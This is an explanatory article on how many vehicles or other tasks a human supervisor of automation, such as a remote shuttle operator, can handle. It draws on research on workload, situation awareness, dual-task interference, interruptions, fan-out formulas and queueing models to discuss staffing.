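# Additional tasks for human supervisors of automated systems: how much they can monitor and control at once

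## What does a human supervisor of automation do, and what counts as an additional task?

A supervisor of automation watches over machines that do their routine work on their own, and steps in when they cannot handle a situation. Pilots supervise autopilots, and control-room staff supervise power plants. Remote operators, a newer group, supervise driverless cars and shuttle buses from a control centre, using cameras, vehicle data and a control link. Supervisors can go for long periods without needing to act.

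A remote operator who oversees a few shuttle buses might seem to have nothing to do for part of each shift. Whether the employer may add more buses, passenger calls or fleet dispatching depends on what the operator is doing during that time, how quickly they can put the extra work down, and what counts as evidence that the supervision is still good enough.

The classic description of the role, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) call supervisory control, comes from *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, watch it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by repeatedly measuring the process through sensors and acting to correct it. For example, a pilot enters an altitude and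 leaves the autopilot to hold it. In a broader sense, the term also covers a computer that processes complex data for display and turns a person's general command into detailed control actions, without immediate feedback to the person. In both senses, an intelligent computer acts as an intermediary between the person and the process, much as a knowledgeable member of staff would.

Automation takes over most of the steering but leaves the decisions to the supervisor, and Sheridan and Hennessy warned that this arrangement remains vulnerable to errors in those decisions. The supervisor's effort is also harder to see than a driver's. A supervisor working out whether a bus has stopped for a red light or because of a fault may touch nothing for a minute, and an employer who counts clicks will record that minute as idle.

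### Watching, advising and driving from a distance

Remote monitoring means watching vehicles to notice which of them need help. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*, do not count it as a separate form of remote operation. They reason that people monitor effectively only with a defined objective, so monitoring always belongs to some further task. This is a fair caution for writing job descriptions, since an instruction such as "keep an eye on these twelve buses" hardly defines a task. Staffing plans still need a separate name for monitoring, because it fills time that looks free.

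In remote assistance, the operator answers a vehicle's request with information or advice, and the vehicle keeps driving itself. In *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024) simulated a typical case, in which a shuttle stops in front of a puddle because its software cannot interpret the buildings reflected in the water. The operator looks at the camera images, recognises the reflections, and clears the shuttle to continue. In another case, a parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the operator marks points on a map for the shuttle to follow around it.

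Remote driving is steering, braking and accelerating a vehicle from a distance in real time. Shi and colleagues distinguish it from remote assistance by where the operator's input goes in the vehicle, whose software senses its surroundings, plans a path and then acts on it. The operator is assisting if the input goes only into the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. This distinction doesn't depend on the operator's equipment. For example, an operator who turned a steering wheel only to show the software that an "obstacle" is a shadow would still be assisting.

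The distinction matters because the time available differs so much. Under the German rules that Schrank and colleagues describe, a vehicle that needs remote assistance must first bring itself to a safe stop, and the operator's help must not be time-critical. A remote driver has to attend continuously once driving begins, and may also have to take over at short notice. *Technical report of the working group "Research Needs in Teleoperation"* (Baumann, Bengler and colleagues, 2023) describes one handover from a moving vehicle in which the remote driver gets at least ten seconds' notice. An operator who is monitoring gets no request and has to notice that something is wrong.

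A single click can also move an operator from relaxed to urgent work. Engineers design driving automation for particular conditions, called its operational design domain. If the software has detected an object and the operator tells it that the area ahead is drivable, the vehicle may disregard the object and enter a situation in which its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. Shi and colleagues therefore hold that the operator must monitor such a manoeuvre continuously. Within the design domain, the operator may give clearance and turn to something else.

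The work varies a great deal even within one form of remote operation. In *Understanding teleoperation*, Nick, Damm and colleagues (2025) compare three invented but plausible cases. In the first, a freight train reports a wrongly set track switch. The problem is clear, fixed cameras show the switch, and there are no passengers or mixed traffic. In the second, a shuttle stops for no obvious reason at an intersection with poor sightlines, and the operator must understand the scene quickly and drive the shuttle through. In the third, a hospital robot finds a corridor blocked, and the operator reroutes it while other robots carry on. A claim about how many machines one person can supervise means little without details of how predictable the requests are, how clear their causes are, how long the operator has to decide, and how many people the operator must talk to.

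### Which tasks are additional?

An additional task is any work beyond the supervisor's present job, so what counts as additional depends on how an organisation defines that job. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) gathered the tasks of a control centre from the research literature and divided them between two roles. The remote operator deals with one vehicle at a time, while the fleet manager watches the whole fleet, handles schedules, charging and dispatching, and answers emergency calls. The paper cites earlier research arguing that one person cannot support a vehicle and oversee a fleet at the same time, because each requires building a demanding mental picture. It accepts that one person could in theory hold both roles, particularly in a small fleet. The argument against combining them is plausible,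 but it does not measure how many vehicles are too many.

The law can also affect what counts as an additional task. German law requires the supervisor to contact the passengers after a vehicle makes this kind of emergency stop, so that call is part of the job. Taking a call from someone who wants to know why the bus is late would be an additional task.

Schrank and colleagues sort second tasks by relevance into work that serves the current request, such as looking up missing information; the operator's other responsibilities, such as a request from another vehicle; and distractions. Looking up information for the current request is part of answering it, so a classification for staffing decisions is more useful if it leaves out such work and separates extra machines from other duties.

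An operator who takes on more machines of the same type uses existing skills and a familiar display, and this is the easiest addition to justify on paper. But the operator must also understand each machine's surroundings, and Nick and colleagues point out that attending to one robot necessarily takes attention away from monitoring the others.

Related duties include passenger calls, dispatching, contact with police or field staff, and the paperwork after an incident. They belong to the same service but require different knowledge and often conversation. Some help with supervision. For example, a dispatcher who has just read about a road closure will understand at once why three buses have stopped. Others keep the operator from watching or listening to the vehicles at all.

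Unrelated work, such as data entry for another department or a game on a phone, has no bearing on the machines. Schrank and colleagues use the rail disaster at Bad Aibling in Bavaria as their example of distraction. A train controller was playing a game on his phone when two trains collided on a single-track line, killing twelve people.

Tasks in all these categories also differ in whether an employer assigned them or the supervisor chose them, and in whether the supervisor can drop them at once. An employer can test an assigned task beforehand, schedule it for quiet hours and build an alarm that interrupts it. Nobody tests a self-chosen task such as a phone game, although the supervisor can wait for a calm moment to start it. A supervisor can drop data entry at once, but not a call from a passenger reporting a medical emergency or the remote driving of a vehicle. Even when a task is as easy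 to drop as the phone was for the controller at Bad Aibling, the supervisor still has to notice when to drop it.

### Workload, situation awareness and how researchers measure them

Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity the work demands. People become stressed when it is too high and bored when it is too low. Occupational scientists in Germany distinguish the load a job imposes from the strain a person feels, and Nick and colleagues stress that the same load can strain two operators differently, or one operator differently on two days. A staffing figure based on the average operator on an average day will therefore not suit everyone.

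In psychologist Mica Endsley's widely used account, situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. In the puddle case, the operator sees buildings and water, understands that the buildings are reflections, and foresees that the shuttle can drive on without hitting anything. A remote operator does this through cameras and a data link, which can delay or distort the scene. Keeping several tasks in mind leaves less working memory for situation awareness.

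Awareness falls on average as workload rises, but knowing how busy an operator is isn't enough to tell how aware they are. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles in an inspection task, and their awareness dropped by about 20% as workload increased. The researchers measured workload both by self-rating and by performance on a secondary task. For half of the participants, awareness was correlated with only one of those measures, and for another 30% with neither.

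The most direct measures are response time, completion time and the number of missed events. Response time runs from when a request appears until the operator accepts it, and completion time runs from acceptance until the operator has resolved the problem. Neither measures the quality of the operator's work, so an operator who clears a vehicle to proceed without looking will score very well on both. Missed events are those the operator should have noticed but did not. To count them, a researcher has to know which events the operator should have noticed, which usually means planting them in a simulation.

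Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* drew on 16 experiments, some with supervisory control tasks. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, and their own performance, effort and frustration. The raw score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted version, each person also judges how much each factor contributed to the workload, as *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* explains.

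*MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviews experiments with a computer test that combines several cockpit-like tasks. Across 19 articles, the average questionnaire score was about 25 for easy versions of the test and 63 for hard ones. But scores ranged from 10 to 56 for the easy versions and from 45 to 77 for the hard ones, so a score of 50 could come from either. This makes the questionnaire a poor basis for a fixed limit, though it is useful for comparing the same people with and without an additional task.

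Measures of situation awareness are more contentious. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, people rate their own understanding of the situation, the demand on their attention and the attention they had to give. The score is

understanding − (demand − supply).

Suppose an operator's SART ratings total 15 for understanding, 9 for demand and 18 for supply, which gives a score of 24. If a second task raises demand to 15, the score falls to 18, even if the operator understands the scene as well as before. SART therefore partly measures workload.

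In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the display and asks questions with right and wrong answers, such as where the nearest pedestrian was, which vehicle was waiting and what was about to happen. Experimenters can't freeze real traffic, and the interruptions are awkward even in a simulator. Still, *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combined 14 systematic reviews covering 38 measurement tools, found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT and recommended it as current best practice. Most of the underlying studies that compared SART with such questions found no significant correlation between them.

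Self-ratings of awareness can differ from performance because people cannot report what they failed to notice. An operator who never saw a cyclist will remember the scene as calm and well understood. Ratings also vary with confidence and with outcomes, since people whose task ended well tend to think afterwards that they had understood it. Salmon's *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* compared three measures of awareness. Only the freeze-and-ask questions correlated with performance, and the three measures did not correlate with one another.

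An awareness score is an imperfect measure of how well someone supervises. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised an earlier synthesis of this association by Endsley for selecting results by their statistical significance, which inflates the apparent effect. Where a study reports both an awareness score and a count of missed events, the misses deserve more weight.

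### What "safely" has to mean

Average response times are a bad guide to safety because they can hide long waits. An operator who answers 99 requests in 10 seconds each and leaves the hundredth waiting for 1,010 seconds has an average response time of 20 seconds. Whether the long wait matters depends on where the vehicle has stopped. A stopped vehicle is usually in a low-risk state, but other people may urgently need it to move. Schrank and colleagues recall an incident in which driverless Cruise robotaxis blocked an ambulance and delayed a patient's journey to hospital.

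Rare events are also easy to miss in testing. If an additional task causes operators to overlook 5% of serious hazards, about 21% of trials with 30 such hazards (0.95^30) would still show no misses and wrongly suggest that the task is safe.

A supervisor can therefore take on an additional task safely only if they still notice, understand and respond to a difficult event in time when it happens at a bad moment, such as halfway through a passenger call, late in a dull shift, or while another vehicle is already waiting. Supervisors with nothing else to do also miss things, so performance should be compared with how the same people handle the same moments without the additional task, rather than with perfection.

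## Why does doing two tasks at once cost time and accuracy?

In laboratory experiments, very easy tasks interfere with each other even when they use different senses and different parts of the body. People walk and talk, or drive and listen to the radio, without obvious trouble, but watching a few buses while answering the phone may be harder than it seems. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviewed decades of this research, much of it based on a single kind of experiment.

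In this experiment, a person receives two signals in quick succession and responds to each as fast as possible. For example, they press one of two buttons depending on the pitch of a tone, then name the highest digit in a display. As the gap between the signals shrinks, the first response usually stays about as fast, but the second becomes slower. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, by loose analogy with the recovery time of a nerve cell. It is often a few hundred milliseconds, and *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* puts it at half a second or more in some cases.

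### Decisions that wait their turn

Pashler's explanation divides each task into perceiving the signal, choosing a response and carrying it out. Perceiving and carrying out can overlap with another task, but people choose only one response at a time. This limit is called the central bottleneck, and Pashler compares it to a bank with a single teller. If the first customer dawdles at the window, both customers leave late, but dawdling afterwards to count the money doesn't delay the second customer. The second customer can also fill out a deposit slip slowly while waiting without leaving any later.

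Experimenters have tested all of these predictions. In one experiment, the first response was either one keypress or a sequence of three. The longer sequence took 489 milliseconds more to finish but delayed the second response by only 64 milliseconds, because the person had already chosen what to press. In other experiments, making the second signal fainter slowed the second response less when the two tasks overlapped, because people did the extra work of seeing the signal during the wait. A confusing rule for the second response added about 60 milliseconds, whatever the gap between the two signals.

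Retrieving something from memory also has to wait, but recognising a familiar sight does not. People could find a green T among red Ts and green Os almost as accurately when they were also choosing a response to a tone. More deliberate visual tasks, such as mentally rotating an image or comparing two nearly equal widths, do seem to have to wait. An operator on a passenger call might therefore spot a familiar warning symbol at once, but have to stop thinking about the call to judge whether a bus can fit past a parked van.

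Merely being ready for two tasks also slows people down. Pashler notes that both responses tend to be slower than in a single task, even when the signals are far apart in time. So an operator who might receive a call at any moment may respond slightly more slowly even while the phone is silent.

Braking is a useful test of the theory because drivers have practised it for years. In *Central interference in driving*, Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006) found that drivers in a simulator braked later when another task came shortly before the lead car's brake lights. In *The existence and impact of the Psychological Refractory Period effect*, Hibberd, Jamson and Carsten (2012) repeated the test with 48 drivers and found the same effect. Drivers braked 174 milliseconds later at the shortest gap between the task and the brake lights than at a gap of 350 milliseconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels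 about 5.4 metres in those extra 174 milliseconds.

The driving study doesn't establish the net effect of having a second task. When the gap between the two tasks was long, drivers braked faster than they did with no second task, probably because the extra signal often preceded a braking event and so served as a warning. On a real road, a ringing phone doesn't warn the driver that the car in front will brake.

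A delay of a fifth of a second matters to a remote driver but hardly affects an operator advising a stopped shuttle. But advising a shuttle takes many seconds of thought. If people can also do this kind of thinking on only one problem at a time, the second problem has to wait until the operator finishes the first. There is less evidence that longer thinking works this way. Pashler mentions informal studies in which silently subtracting sevens from a number interfered dramatically with choosing responses, and less with watching for signals.

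### One at a time, or both more slowly?

Other psychologists think that people divide a limited mental capacity between tasks, so that both continue at once but more slowly. Suppose two vehicles need help at the same moment, and each problem takes 10 seconds of undivided thought. An operator who works on one at a time solves the first problem after 10 seconds and the second after 20, while an operator who splits their capacity equally solves both after 20. Splitting therefore delays the first solution without speeding up the second. This calculation assumes that the total amount of thinking is fixed and that dividing it wastes nothing, which may be too simple.

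The standard experiment can't easily show whether people can share mental capacity between two tasks, because participants are usually told to put the first task first, and someone able to share might choose not to. Pashler therefore ran a version in which people were told to give both tasks equal weight. If they had shared capacity, both responses should have been moderately slow. Instead, most people finished one task and then the other, while the rest held back the first response and gave both together. Pashler accepted that one such experiment could not rule out sharing.

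In *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance*, Meyer and Kieras (1997) simulated the same kind of data with a model in which people can apply separate sets of rules to two tasks at the same time. In that case, working serially may be a strategy people adopt. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* still presents the structural and strategic explanations as rivals. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* objects that hundreds of studies have assigned delays to a stage of processing without explaining why that stage is so limited. The objection to the explanation is fair, but the delays themselves are among the more robust findings in the field.

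Managers can make staffing decisions without settling this dispute. Under both accounts, when two events require a decision at the same moment, at least one response is late, and the delay grows with the amount of thought the other event requires. Under both, an operator can also watch for simple, familiar signals while thinking about something else. The accounts differ more over whether instructions or training could remove the delay, though practice can shorten it.

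### Why some pairs of tasks interfere more than others

A single pool of capacity would make it irrelevant whether the second task was a phone call or a text message, provided both were equally hard. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, proposes several pools instead. According to this multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pool. Wickens distinguishes the pools along four dimensions:

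- the stage of processing, with perceiving and thinking on one side and choosing and carrying out actions on the other;
- the code, which is spatial or verbal, and which for responses separates manual control from speech;
- the sense, which is sight or hearing;
- the visual channel, which is focal vision for recognising objects and reading, or ambient vision for sensing movement and orientation.

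Wickens treats the central bottleneck as a special case in which the pool of mental resources for choosing responses is so small that people have to do tasks more or less one at a time.

The theory can be used to score a pair of tasks from 0 to 8. Each task gets 0 points for demand if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair then gets up to 4 points for conflict, one for each dimension on which the tasks overlap.

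A remote operator watching video of a complicated junction is doing a difficult task that is mainly visual and spatial. At the same time, the operator might talk to a passenger about the timetable or read a short text message. The table below gives illustrative ratings for both of these additional tasks and for a harder call, in which a frightened passenger describes where in the bus someone has collapsed.

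| Added to watching video | Demand | Same stage | Same code | Same sense | Same visual channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy talk with a passenger | 2 + 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Reading a short text message | 2 + 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Difficult call about a location | 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The text message interferes more than the easy conversation because the operator needs their eyes for both the message and the main task. The difficult call scores as high as the message because it demands more thought than the easy conversation and makes the operator picture one place while looking at another. A rule that permits calls and forbids texting would allow the difficult call despite its equally high score.

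The result also depends on how finely one scores the tasks. Horrey and Wickens (2003), in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness*, list eight kinds of resource and give each pairing a conflict value, up to 1 for two spoken responses at once. If watching video takes focal vision and spatial thinking, and reading takes focal vision and verbal thinking, the four pairings add up to 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.6. Conversation takes hearing words, verbal thinking and speaking. Its six pairings with video have smaller values but also add up to 2.6, so talking no longer has an advantage over reading once answering is included. If the operator also types a reply to the written message, the total for reading rises to 3.6.

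Horrey and Wickens compared this kind of prediction with the performance of 25 drivers in a simulator, who read back phone numbers that they either heard or saw on one of two displays. The predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the extra task slowed responses to road hazards, though that figure rests on only three data points. The model accounted for 85% of the variation in how quickly drivers responded to the phone numbers, but only 2% of the variation in lane keeping. The drivers apparently maintained their steering and let their performance on the other tasks decline.

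Hibberd and colleagues found a similar pattern in braking. Drivers took 1,052 milliseconds to brake after a visual task and 921 after an auditory one. Overlapping the tasks delayed braking by 291 milliseconds when the other task had a visual signal and a manual response, and by 96 when it required a spoken response to a sound. This difference fits the theory, but the effect of the gap between the tasks did not vary significantly with the type of task.

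The theory leaves out much that an employer would want to know. It ranks combinations of tasks but doesn't specify when performance becomes unacceptable, and its total score doesn't show which of the two tasks will suffer. It barely accounts for confusion between similar content, such as two bus numbers that an operator is trying to remember at once. The scores also understate the risk that a bus will move off unseen while the operator is reading the phone.

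### Losing one's place

Operators can avoid some of this interference by doing one task and then the other, but switching between tasks also takes time. In experiments from 1927 that Pashler describes, people alternated between two rules for the same material, such as reading a number aloud and adding six to it. Alternating took hundreds of milliseconds longer per item than repeating one rule. The delay was this large because the same item called for a different response under each rule. A supervisor of two makes of shuttle could face the same difficulty if a flashing symbol meant "door open" on one make and "sensor fault" on the other.

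Returning to an unfinished task takes time too. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008), students programming a simulated video recorder repeatedly had to stop to track a moving symbol. They took 949 milliseconds on average between clicks without interruptions, but 1,548 milliseconds to make the first click after an interruption.

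The researchers explain this by the fading of memory. The intention to take the next step weakens during the interruption, quickly at first and then more slowly, unless the person can rehearse it. In a second experiment, with interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds, the time to resume closely followed

1,032 + 189.4 × ln(length of the interruption in seconds) milliseconds.

This gives about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.5 after 13 seconds and 1.8 after 58 seconds. The increase began to level off between 13 and 23 seconds. The share of wrong first steps rose from 2% after the shortest interruptions to 10% after the two longest. Traffic keeps moving during an interruption, unlike a video recorder, so a remote operator who returns to a live scene will probably need longer than these students did.

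Very short interruptions can cause errors without causing much delay. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, taught 300 students a routine of seven steps, whose order they could remember from the word UNRAVEL. Each step required a simple choice about a letter and a digit on the screen, such as whether one of them was underlined or in italics. After the seventh step, the students started again at the first. Every six steps on average, a short code appeared, and they had to type it before doing the next step.

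When students were interrupted to type a four-character code, which took 4.4 seconds on average, they skipped or repeated part of the sequence 5.8% of the time on the first step afterwards, compared with 1.8% on later steps. Two-letter codes took only 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step of the routine, but still raised these errors from 2.0% to 4.3%. After interruptions, students judged the letters and digits as accurately as before, but sometimes at the wrong point in the sequence.

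The students also barely slowed down. Their first response took about 0.3 seconds longer after the four-character codes and was not delayed after the two-letter ones. An employer who recorded only response times would have concluded the shorter interruption was harmless.

The screen in this experiment did not indicate which step came next. Altmann and colleagues point out that in many earlier studies, interruptions slowed people down without causing more errors, possibly because the displays showed more information that helped them work out where they had left off. The UNRAVEL students' situation is more like that of a remote operator following an incident procedure from memory than that of an operator whose screen marks the last completed step.

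Interruptions can affect people's judgement as well as the order in which they do things. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, people who returned to a decision after an interruption seemed to use only some of the information they had gathered before it. An operator who noticed a cyclist behind a bus and then took a call might clear the bus to reverse without thinking of the cyclist again.

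### How people choose what to attend to

In 1972, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner became so absorbed in a possible landing-gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude, and the aircraft crashed into the Florida Everglades. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, use this case to show that people under high workload do not always drop the least important task. Interference scores do not help predict which task a person will attend to when they cannot do both.

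Their answer builds on SEEV, a model of where people look that is named after its four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. People tend to look where something stands out, where their eyes can move easily, where they expect something new, and where the information matters. For example, a remote operator will look often at a camera view of a busy crossing on the next screen, but seldom at a distant corner showing a battery reading that has not changed all day. An important warning in that corner needs to flash or sound, because little else will draw the operator's eyes there.

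The Strategic Task Overload Management (STOM) model applies the same idea to whole tasks. At each moment, an overloaded person either stays with the current task or switches to one that is waiting. A waiting task is more attractive if it is easy, interesting, important or salient. Interest and importance also make people stay with a task they have begun.

Wickens and colleagues estimated parts of the model from 31 experiments. People stayed with the current task about 60% of the time. In many of these experiments, people were told to do two tasks equally often and in random order, which would mean staying half the time, so they were only modestly reluctant to switch. When people chose between an easier and a harder task, they picked the easier one 63% of the time. Most of the tasks lasted about a second or less, and many participants were not truly overloaded, so the direction of these tendencies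 is a better guide to behaviour in a control centre than the percentages.

The evidence on importance is sparser and less reassuring. In a flight simulation, a task's priority influenced how long pilots stayed with it, but not necessarily how likely they were to turn to it. In later experiments with the battery of cockpit-like tasks described earlier, people chose an easy task that stood out on the screen over one they rated as more interesting and more important. A routine call on a ringing phone is likewise easier and more noticeable than a bus that has stopped for an unknown reason without triggering an alarm.

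## How do spare time, queues and surges limit what one supervisor can take on?

A supervisor who helps a machine for one minute and can then ignore it for ten can help other machines during those ten minutes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, turned this observation into a formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working acceptably.

The formula needs two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long the supervisor can leave a machine alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor then needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. A machine that alternates between the two takes up IT / (NT + IT) of the supervisor's time. The supervisor runs out of time when the shares of all the machines add up to one, so

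fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, each machine takes an eleventh of the supervisor's time, so the fan-out is 11. While the supervisor helps one machine, the other ten run by themselves.

Olsen and Goodrich call the time a supervisor has left after attending to a machine "free time", which can go to more machines or to other work. A duty that takes 12 minutes of every hour uses a fifth of the supervisor's time and lowers the fan-out in this example from 11 to 8.8. An employer can therefore fill an operator's idle minutes with extra buses or paperwork, but can't use the same minutes for both.

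### Why the formula promises too much

The formula assumes that the machines are identical and independent, that they need help in perfect rotation, and that the supervisor notices each need immediately and switches without losing time. A supervisor at the limit would also have no time to rest. Eleven is therefore an upper limit, and probably well above what anyone could sustain for a shift.

Neglect time and interaction time are also hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. People actually left the robots alone for much less time than this. They redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends, and they often set short goals because they didn't trust the robots with long ones. Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help and recalling what it was doing,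 and Olsen and Wood expected both to take longer with more robots.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the formula with 12 people who used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. People with two robots kept adjusting their routes, so the measured neglect time was short. People with eight left each robot alone for much longer, partly because the robots were travelling farther. As a result, the predicted fan-out rose almost in proportion to the number of robots people already had. Teams did best with four to six robots, and only the measurements taken with six and eight robots gave predictions in that range. An employer who timed an operator with two buses could get a misleadingly low figure because the operator had time to make extra adjustments.

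### Machines that wait for help

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting (WT). A machine may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help. Their version is

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

One minute of waiting in the earlier example cuts the fan-out from 11 to 6.

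Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulation where 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, while the supervisors changed the plans when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated commander. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Unnoticed waits, which the researchers defined as times when an aircraft needed attention and the supervisor was doing nothing, averaged 264 seconds. The larger share of the delay therefore arose when an employer watching the supervisors would have seen spare time.

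Adding the waits lowered the estimated fan-out in the harder sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning software. The 36% fall came with the most automated version, in which the aircraft armed and fired their weapons unless the supervisor vetoed it within 30 seconds. People had particular trouble with a version that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft, and the estimate fell below the four they were supposed to supervise. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

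The extended formula is probably too pessimistic about queues. If six machines each run for ten minutes, wait for one and receive help for one, the supervisor spends six of every twelve minutes helping. The formula treats the other six minutes as used up, which makes sense if the supervisor spent them failing to notice waiting machines. But when a machine waits in a queue, the supervisor is busy helping another machine, and the formula has already counted that time. This may partly explain why Crandall and Cummings found that predictions with waits, though more consistent than those without, were lower than the fan-out they observed.

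Waiting times also change with the number of machines, so a figure measured with four aircraft can't simply be reused for twelve. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to calculate how waits grow as an operator takes on more work.

### An additional task as part of the queue

Suppose one remote operator looks after 20 vehicles, and each asks for help once an hour on average. A request takes 60 seconds on average, so the operator is busy for 20 minutes of the hour. This share of working time, here 33%, is called utilisation. If requests come at random times and vary in length in the way the simplest queueing model assumes (an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones), the average wait is

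60 seconds × utilisation / (1 − utilisation) = 30 seconds.

Two thirds of the vehicles get help immediately. The rest find the operator busy and wait 90 seconds on average.

Now the employer adds 12 minutes an hour of other work that the operator can't interrupt, such as phone calls. Utilisation rises to 53%, so the operator is still idle for almost half the hour. The table shows how long vehicles wait if the operator takes everything in order of arrival, and if vehicles go ahead of other work that hasn't started.

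| Operator's work | Utilisation | Average wait, in order of arrival | Average wait, vehicles first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 vehicles only | 33% | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Plus 12 minutes an hour in one-minute pieces | 53% | 69 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Plus 12 minutes an hour in three-minute pieces | 53% | 120 seconds | 84 seconds |

The same 12 minutes delay vehicles much more when they come in longer pieces, because a vehicle that needs help during a long call has to wait for the call to end. Giving vehicles priority helps, but the operator still has to finish the current call. If the operator could drop the other work instantly, vehicles would again wait only 30 seconds, but the interruptions would cause the delays and skipped steps described earlier.

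Here too, the average wait doesn't show how many requests wait a long time. About 9% of requests wait more than two minutes when the supervisor handles only vehicles, rising to about 21% when the one-minute pieces of additional work are added and everything is taken in order of arrival.

If requests then triple, the vehicles alone take up the whole hour, and any other work pushes the operator past 100%. Even a short surge leaves a backlog. If requests arrive at 90 an hour for 20 minutes, the operator answers 20 of the 30, and ten vehicles are waiting when the surge ends. New requests keep arriving at the normal rate, so the operator needs about another 15 minutes to catch up.

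### Is 70% a limit?

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies for a rule of thumb that performance suffers when a supervisor is busy more than 70% of the time. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, trace the rule to research on air traffic control. In 1978, Schmidt modelled controllers' work as a queue and found that the average delay rose rapidly as the share of time they were busy went from 65% to 75%. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain reported that people redirecting cruise missiles did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, and a later study of people working with several unmanned aircraft found a similar effect.

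Delays can rise like this without any mental breaking point. In the simple queue above, the average wait goes from 111 seconds at 65% utilisation to 180 seconds at 75% and 540 seconds at 90%. The wait grows faster as utilisation rises, with no sudden change at 70%. The missile study is better evidence about people because it measured their performance.

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment of their own, in which 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. Short breaks separated the stretches of work, and the researchers calculated utilisation from the start of each break, so it climbed from about 33% to 90% as a stretch went on. The chance of an error followed a straight line:

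0.235 + 0.136 × utilisation.

This gives an error rate of about 30% when a student had been busy half the time, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. Errors rose gradually, with no sudden collapse. But the design can't separate the effect of being busier from that of having worked longer since the last break, and the students were already struggling at all three levels of busyness, getting about a third of their decisions wrong.

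The rule is a reasonable warning sign for routine work that can wait. It is too lenient for urgent requests, because at 70% utilisation the operator is busy when seven out of ten randomly timed requests arrive. The rule's usefulness also depends on the period over which the employer averages utilisation. An operator who is busy for 42 minutes without a pause and then idle for 18 has an hourly utilisation of exactly 70%.

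Planning for a surge gives a much lower limit on ordinary workload. If requests can triple, an operator who must be busy less than 70% of the time during the surge can be busy no more than about 23% of the time on an ordinary day. To handle surges, operators need the spare time that an employer would like to fill.

### Sharing the work among several operators

Most control centres can reduce this problem by pooling operators, so that any free operator takes the next request from any vehicle. Suppose five operators each have their own 20 vehicles, as in the example above, with an average wait of 30 seconds. If they share all 100 vehicles, the average wait falls to about half a second, because a vehicle waits only when all five operators are busy. Three operators could serve the same 100 vehicles with an average wait of about 13 seconds, so a manager might well give the other two other tasks.

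*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a mathematical study of remote-operation centres for automated vehicles, also found that such centres can greatly reduce staffing. The saving depends on vehicles needing help at different times. When a storm or power cut affects them all at once, their requests arrive together, and operators who would normally be free are busy too. If every vehicle's requests tripled, five operators would have no free time, and three could answer only 60% of the requests.

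In the extreme case, all 100 vehicles need help at the same moment. If each request takes a minute, five operators need 20 minutes to answer them all, and the average wait is nine and a half minutes. Pooling makes no difference here, because five separate operators with 20 requests each would take just as long. If no other requests came in that hour, utilisation would still be only 33%.

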